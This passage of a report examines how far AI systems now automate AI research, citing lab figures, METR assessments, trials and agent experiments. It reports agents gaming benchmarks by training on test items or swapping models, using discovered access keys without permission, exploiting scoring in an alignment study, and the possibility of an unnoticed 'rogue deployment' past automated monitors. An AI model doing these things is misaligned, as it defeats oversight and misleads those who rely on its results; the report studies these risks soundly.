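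Different inputs could reverse this result or reinforce it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold increase. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent. If engineers had only become twice as productive, the 9 per cent would shrink to about 4. Research effort may also be growing faster than the threefold rate they assume, now that companies run so many coding agents, and that would raise the threshold. "Not yet" is still the best reading of these numbers, because the most doubtful one, the fourfold gain, is probably an exaggeration.

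A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress while companies keep adding chips and staff, as they do now. Revenue from better AI also pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this slower economic loop in their theory but not in their calculation.

### The time between rounds

The equations so far treat software as improving continuously, like water filling a tank. In reality a developer has to finish an improved system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the "generation time" and argues that economists have neglected it. (He also uses the letter r for something else, the whole exponent 1+λ−β, though his r and the one used here pass 1 at the same point.)

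An old example by Ray Solomonoff illustrates Ord's argument. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and the researchers are themselves programs that run on the computers. The second doubling then takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. This result requires each round of improvement to be shorter than the last, with no lower limit on its length. If every round took at least three months, for example, at most four would fit in a year, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity, however large each gain is. Ord proves more generally that ability grows without bound in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their gains add up to infinity.

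No one working on these models expects infinite intelligence, but Ord's result changes the likely course of events before any such point. He considers it plausible that each round improves AI systems by a similar percentage. In that case, growth would speed up while automation kept shortening the rounds. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and later level off as further improvements ran out.

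In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while a large training run takes three months. Either each new generation would have to contain several doublings, or most of the doublings would have to come from changes that do not need a new run.

In Ord's examples, the time per round ranges from seconds, for redesigning the software that surrounds a model, through months, for pre-training, to decades, for a new kind of chip-making machine. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly because each changes only a small part of the system. He also warns against reading too much into a few months of accelerating growth. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, its growth rate could keep rising in that way forever without the measure ever becoming infinite. He suggests that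 AI companies report their generation times, which would also give outsiders the dates they need to measure development cycles.

### Faster progress and shorter cycles

In most of these models, progress means improvement per month, which can rise a great deal while the development cycle changes much less. For example, a company might have a twelve-month cycle, with nine months of work on data, code, experiments and tests and a three-month training run. It finishes each generation before starting the next. If AI systems make 80 per cent of the nine months' work ten times faster, that part shrinks from 7.2 months to about 0.7, while the other 1.8 months of work and the training run take as long as before. The new cycle lasts about 5.5 months.

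Although 80 per cent of the work has become ten times faster, generations follow each other only about twice as fast. Making that 80 per cent infinitely fast would save just three more weeks. Even if AI systems did all the work instantly, the cycle would still last three months, because speeding up the work alone does not shorten the training run.

The company could also speed up its progress while keeping its twelve-month cycle, by using the faster work to try many more ideas before each run. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, once the pace is ten times today's, software quality would improve roughly a hundredfold within one three-month cycle.

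The 1.8 months of work that AI systems have not sped up now make up more than two-thirds of the working time in the cycle. If people spend those months reading test results and deciding what behaviour to reward, a company in a hurry has the most working time left to save on those tasks. Shortening them could reduce people's influence, although the company would have to choose to do so.

Shorter training runs would lower the three-month limit. As algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less training, and halving the run in the example would shorten the cycle to about four months. But the developer could instead keep the run at three months and get a stronger model, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

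The other way to shorten the cycle is to run pre-training once and improve the same model through repeated rounds of post-training. A round with two weeks of work and one week of training would take three weeks. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go. Ord's doubts about fast loops apply particularly to repeated post-training, because everything the model learned in pre-training stays the same. Every few weeks, a developer that shortened its cycle this way would repeat the stage of training that most directly shapes a model's drives.

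## What AI developers report about AI work in their own laboratories

The economic models depend on how much AI research AI systems already do and how much faster the research goes as a result, neither of which outsiders can observe. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026, and in November METR published an assessment that drew on Anthropic's internal records. Most of the figures describe how much work people have handed over to AI systems. Only a few are about the pace of progress, and hardly any are about the length of a development cycle or who decides what the next model will be like.

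### From suggested snippets to delegated projects

Until 2023, Anthropic's engineers wrote code much as engineers at other technology companies did. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, they then began asking chatbots for short snippets and copying the output into their text editors. From 2025, coding agents could write and edit entire files. By 2026, agents could also run the code and pass hours of work to other agents.

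AI's ability to run code seems to have increased engineers' output more than its ability to write code. Engineers had chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but the amount of code each engineer merged per day (added to the company's shared codebase) did not rise. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. An agent can run a program, see the error message and try again, which engineers had to do themselves when they used chatbots.

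Agents now also find faults in training runs. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that one obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

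Other projects are much larger. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presents it as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the estimate is not a measure of time saved.

The pattern at OpenAI is similar. In January 2026, its researchers used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they used agents more for every kind of research activity, and use rose notably for technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

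OpenAI sorted this work using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The list covers deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, and analysing and communicating the results. OpenAI found that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to scale up an experiment may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines.

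In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that people increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code too.

### How much of the work AI systems do

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding tool as a research preview. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more if scripts and experimental code count too.

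The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This increase suggests that 80 per cent is too low an estimate of Claude's share. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of the code, the remaining 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. It seems unlikely that people typed that much at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Anthropic says that its method misses some of Claude's lines and that the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person wrote.

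Neither figure measures progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. If an agent writes 300 lines to do what a careful engineer would do in 50, the longer version counts as more output. Code for a customer website also counts as much as code for training a new model.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a measure of how automated AI R&D is. It uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

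Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives a starting point of 1 per cent in March. Both can be right, since the share could have risen from just under 1 per cent to 1 per cent in a month. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By this measure, about a quarter of the work had moved from AI assistance to AI leading under supervision, and most of the rest was still AI-assisted.

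Anthropic calculated the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which is hard to reconstruct from messages. An engineer who corrected an agent five times may have mentioned only the result to colleagues. Such errors could not easily explain the rise from almost nothing to 26 per cent, but the exact share is less certain.

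OpenAI measures running time instead. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, equivalent to each researcher keeping one agent running day and night. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the humans' total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time counts equally whether or not an agent solves the problem.

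Use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

These figures do not show which company has automated more. Each company chose its own measure, and a share of merged code, a share of research work and a ratio of hours have no common unit.

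### How well agents do it

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

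Anthropic explains that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have presumably already removed the worst inefficiencies from the code for a large training run, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because the models had the same task. It shows that models have improved very rapidly at work where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the answer.

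Longer and vaguer tasks are harder to score. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. OpenAI's success rates also generally rose between January and July, but more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI could count a task as a success even if a researcher had corrected the agent, whereas Anthropic requires the agent to succeed without needing corrections.

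In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can therefore meet the definition even if people have to step in regularly.

Anthropic has also let AI agents run a research project from start to finish, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000.

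The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. People would still have had to notice that a nearly perfect score did not mean the problem was almost solved.

To test research judgement more directly, Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions in which its researchers had worked on open-ended problems with Claude and had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, in 51 per cent of cases, and those of Mythos Preview, in April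 2026, in 64 per cent.

The models had an advantage because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Newer models are evidently better than older ones at choosing a next step, but the test is no evidence that they choose better than the staff overall.

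### Whether progress has become faster

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues considered this fourfold gain very likely too high, and Anthropic also expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

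Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. The employees put little effort into answering informal polls, and a gain for one person does not speed up the company by the same amount. If ten researchers each prepare experiments 12 times as fast but share a fixed number of chips, most experiments will have to wait.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) focuses on how quickly the company's models improve. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version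 of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. The index may also exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

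METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, but it did estimate a smaller speed-up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a new model's tests, put it at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Its central estimates still fall slightly short of a doubling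 due to AI, but the true figure could be on either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic already seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become important bottlenecks. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

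Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Even if the pace of improvement really had doubled, that would not show that the development cycle had become shorter. Training dates come closer to measuring the cycle's length. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. These dates are only one or two months apart, but like release dates, they mark the ends of projects that may have overlapped, so the gaps between them may not show how long each project took.

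### Who checks the figures

A Claude model judged whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded and whether its research suggestions were better than a person's, and Anthropic's models also rated the work for the automation index. If those models tend to overrate work that resembles their own, all three results are too high. The comparison with strong human choices is some evidence against a large bias, because the judge preferred the researcher's choice about 80 per cent of the time, but a smaller bias is still possible. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI R&D was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

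Staff surveys can be incomplete. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one respondent never directly answered a key question about how likely it was that modest improvements to the model's tools would soon let it replace a researcher. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

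Companies also have commercial reasons to advertise how much their products can do. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account, along with many sincere beliefs. METR's visit took place while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But advertising does not explain everything the companies publish. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its figures at the same time as its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

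Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this decision, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also accepts that the gaps make METR's work harder to check. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, so its conclusion is more independent than the company's own figures.

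### The choices that people still make

People at AI laboratories have handed much of the execution of their work, and a growing part of the review, to AI systems. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can be merged. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something, but it would have missed the remaining two-thirds.

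AI systems and other software also do most of the monitoring. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. People may well see the worst cases, but they depend on the software to find them.

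Agents could also act without anyone's approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study's conclusion that those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Even if people keep the formal decisions, they can't correct work they don't know about.

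Most of the choices people still make concern direction. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

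People also decide how to divide the computing power. In one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share that went to safety was about 12 per cent. If work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

None of the headline figures separates out the choices that most directly shape a model's drives, such as what counts as good behaviour and what instructions an AI grader receives. An agent that speeds up training code and an agent that writes examples of good behaviour can both count as AI doing research, but only the second does much to shape the next model's drives. Once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, Anthropic expects them to stop writing code entirely and spend their time reviewing Claude's.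 They would still choose the goals but would have to judge the results from far more code than they could read.

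## Experiments and field studies on coding assistants and research agents

Employees of AI companies can estimate how much faster they work with AI, but they cannot repeat the same week without it. A randomised trial comes closer to that comparison because it randomly selects which tasks people may do with AI. Other researchers have followed developers in their ordinary jobs, and several teams have had AI agents do AI research on their own.

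### Developers working with assistants

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

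The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings than the developers had.

Because the developers described each task before the coin toss, they could not make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting one task into several. But the setting was hard for AI. The developers knew their code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines and had strict quality standards, and only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so it may have been slight. The tools are also out of date. Still, the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason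 to distrust staff surveys like Anthropic's. METR (2026), which has run its own survey on AI use, thinks the most severe problem with surveys is that people have difficulty with complicated numerical questions.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These results suggest that AI no longer slowed developers down, but METR (2026) calls them an unreliable signal.

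Trials of this kind get harder to run as the tools improve. The main problem for METR was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that barred it for half their tasks. Of those who did join, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

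### From code to finished software

Field studies include more people, but those people choose when to start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a business-software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

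The company was pushing everyone to produce more, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods gave average effects of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. Hao He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

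The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the engineers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

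The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal defects that nobody had noticed yet. People at this company also reviewed a smaller share of what went into their product, which is the more important result for human influence.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines code changes in open-source AI research from 224 organisations. It finds that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

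Writing more code also does not bring an equal increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

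| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Part of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may reflect longer code. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more code is a poor substitute for people's time. For example, in a single stage where code and human effort count equally and people work the same hours, twice as much code gives 21 per cent more finished work, and even unlimited code gives only 26 per cent more.

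Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not increase in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied.

AI laboratories may lose less of the gain than this, because a script for an experiment can be useful after running once, without a release or any customers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic doubts, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him.

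### Agents that train other models

In other experiments, agents work without human help. The experiments in which an agent post-trains another model are the closest to Hendrycks's argument, because post-training is a small version of building a successor.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small pre-trained model, one chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent had to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. The researchers chose the models, tests and scoring, while the agent found its own training data, chose the method and wrote the code.

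In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short programs. It collected about 200,000 training examples, but the first attempt at training took more than half of the ten hours and timed out 38 per cent of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file and then trained again with 30,000. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent, and using Claude cost $4.62.

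The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the untrained models and 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained. The untrained models scored 18.1 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching models to answer in the right format.

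The human teams had far more computing power, but they had to build models that were good at many things. An agent could train a model for a single test, and in a few cases its model scored higher than the human teams' model. One agent trained a Google model to use software tools correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Some also found access keys for other AI services and used them without permission. An AI judge checked whether agents had used forbidden training data or swapped models, and the researchers gave any run it caught the same score as the untrained model.

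The scores date from March 2026 and are already outdated. The best score had more than doubled in the five months before that, from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.9 per cent. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) used the same test on newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and on systems built specifically for post-training.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a larger model against more serious human competition. They entered their Amazon system in a public contest, run by the chip company NVIDIA, to improve a model's ability to solve logic puzzles. The contest drew about 4,000 entries. Eight agents worked in parallel in each of four rounds, and another agent used their results to plan the next round. The system scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and was in eighth place when the paper appeared.

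People gave the agents a working training set-up that already scored 0.80, so the agents had to improve a sound design, not invent one. They closed most of the gap between that score and the top entry's. Nobody has repeated the campaign. The system also checked the public scoreboard between rounds, so the final score is not a completely fresh test. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but had no human result for comparison.

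By the third round, the agents had raised their internal test score to 0.93, but the public score was stuck at 0.85. The planning agent concluded that the internal score had become misleading and asked for changes that might lower it while raising the public score. In the last round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the public score rose to 0.86.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the research process itself. It is certainly more than adjusting settings, but the rise of 0.01 is small enough to be due to chance. People had also written a rule that the public scoreboard took priority over the internal score, and the planning agent could not change it. The agent could tell that the internal score was misleading because people had given it the scoreboard as a better measure.

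### Agents that do alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, so automating it affects human influence directly. The previous section described an Anthropic experiment in which agents scored 97 per cent and two researchers scored 23 per cent at training a strong model under a weak model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two researchers spent a week adjusting four existing methods. The agents could invent new methods and submit answers for scoring without limit.

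The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. An agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score went up. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

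Outside the original test, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods in its real training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly. During the search, the agents did much better when people gave each one a different broad direction to explore. Without this, they soon converged on the same few ideas.

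In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made cheating harder and broadened the comparison with humans. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power-seeking and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for post-training methods that would reduce it. The score combined three to five tests and fell to zero if any one of them showed no improvement. A separate test that the agents never saw checked whether the improvement was real.

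The best methods reduced all ten behaviours on the hidden tests, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven behaviours for which people had also proposed methods, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The human proposals came from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours for an idea but could not test it and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

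Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results. Wen and colleagues had found that human direction helped, but they used an older model on a different problem and gave broad directions instead of specific ideas. Cheating was rarer this time. Automated monitoring found it in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed post-training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model came close to the released Opus 4.8 on the ten behaviours. The training used about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published recipes use for alignment. The comparison covers only those ten behaviours, but it shows that Sonnet 5 changed the drives of a model much more capable than the small ones in the other experiments, in a direction that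 people had chosen. An AI system can therefore do a large part of this work without people losing influence, provided that the tests measure what people care about.

### Research questions without a score

In all these experiments, agents could try many methods and keep whichever scored highest, but much research has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results.

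The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders, who had written the original papers, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way, which made them well qualified but perhaps less open to a different approach. Still, the agents had far more time than in PostTrainBench, so lack of time alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

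Without a score, failures can also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then release a model they wrongly believed was safe. Chen and colleagues chose their ten behaviours partly to avoid this danger, because public tests for them already exist. No comparable test exists for hidden goals in a model more capable than its examiners.

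METR also uses scored tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has each AI model attempt every task about eight times and fits a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

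Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, because METR considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly all the tasks fails too rarely to show at what task length its success rate would drop to half.

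The newest papers mostly fit the division between scored tasks and open questions. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have improved results on PostTrainBench by organising the agents' work better, for example by keeping records of what they have tried. RSI-Dojo also generates practice tasks from which a model can learn to post-train other models. These systems are still judged by their scores on tests that someone else has chosen.

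*EvoTrainer* (2026) gives agents a little more freedom. They can change both the training and the diagnostic tools they use to judge a training run, but they do not control the final test. They beat a human-designed training method by 4.39 points on a coding test. *G-CAST* (2026), on AI systems for online shopping, similarly describes earlier work as pursuing a goal fixed in advance. It also addresses how to recognise when the goal is out of date because customers want something new.

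Many experiments have tested agents on scored tasks, often against human competitors who were at a disadvantage, but outside experts have judged an agent's answer to an open question in only two cases. Scored tasks are also much easier to study. With so few cases, agents may be better at open-ended research than two rejected papers suggest, and newer models may already have improved. But claims that agents can choose what is worth studying need separate evidence, because high scores on tests set by others do not show that ability.

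### From faster tasks to a shorter cycle

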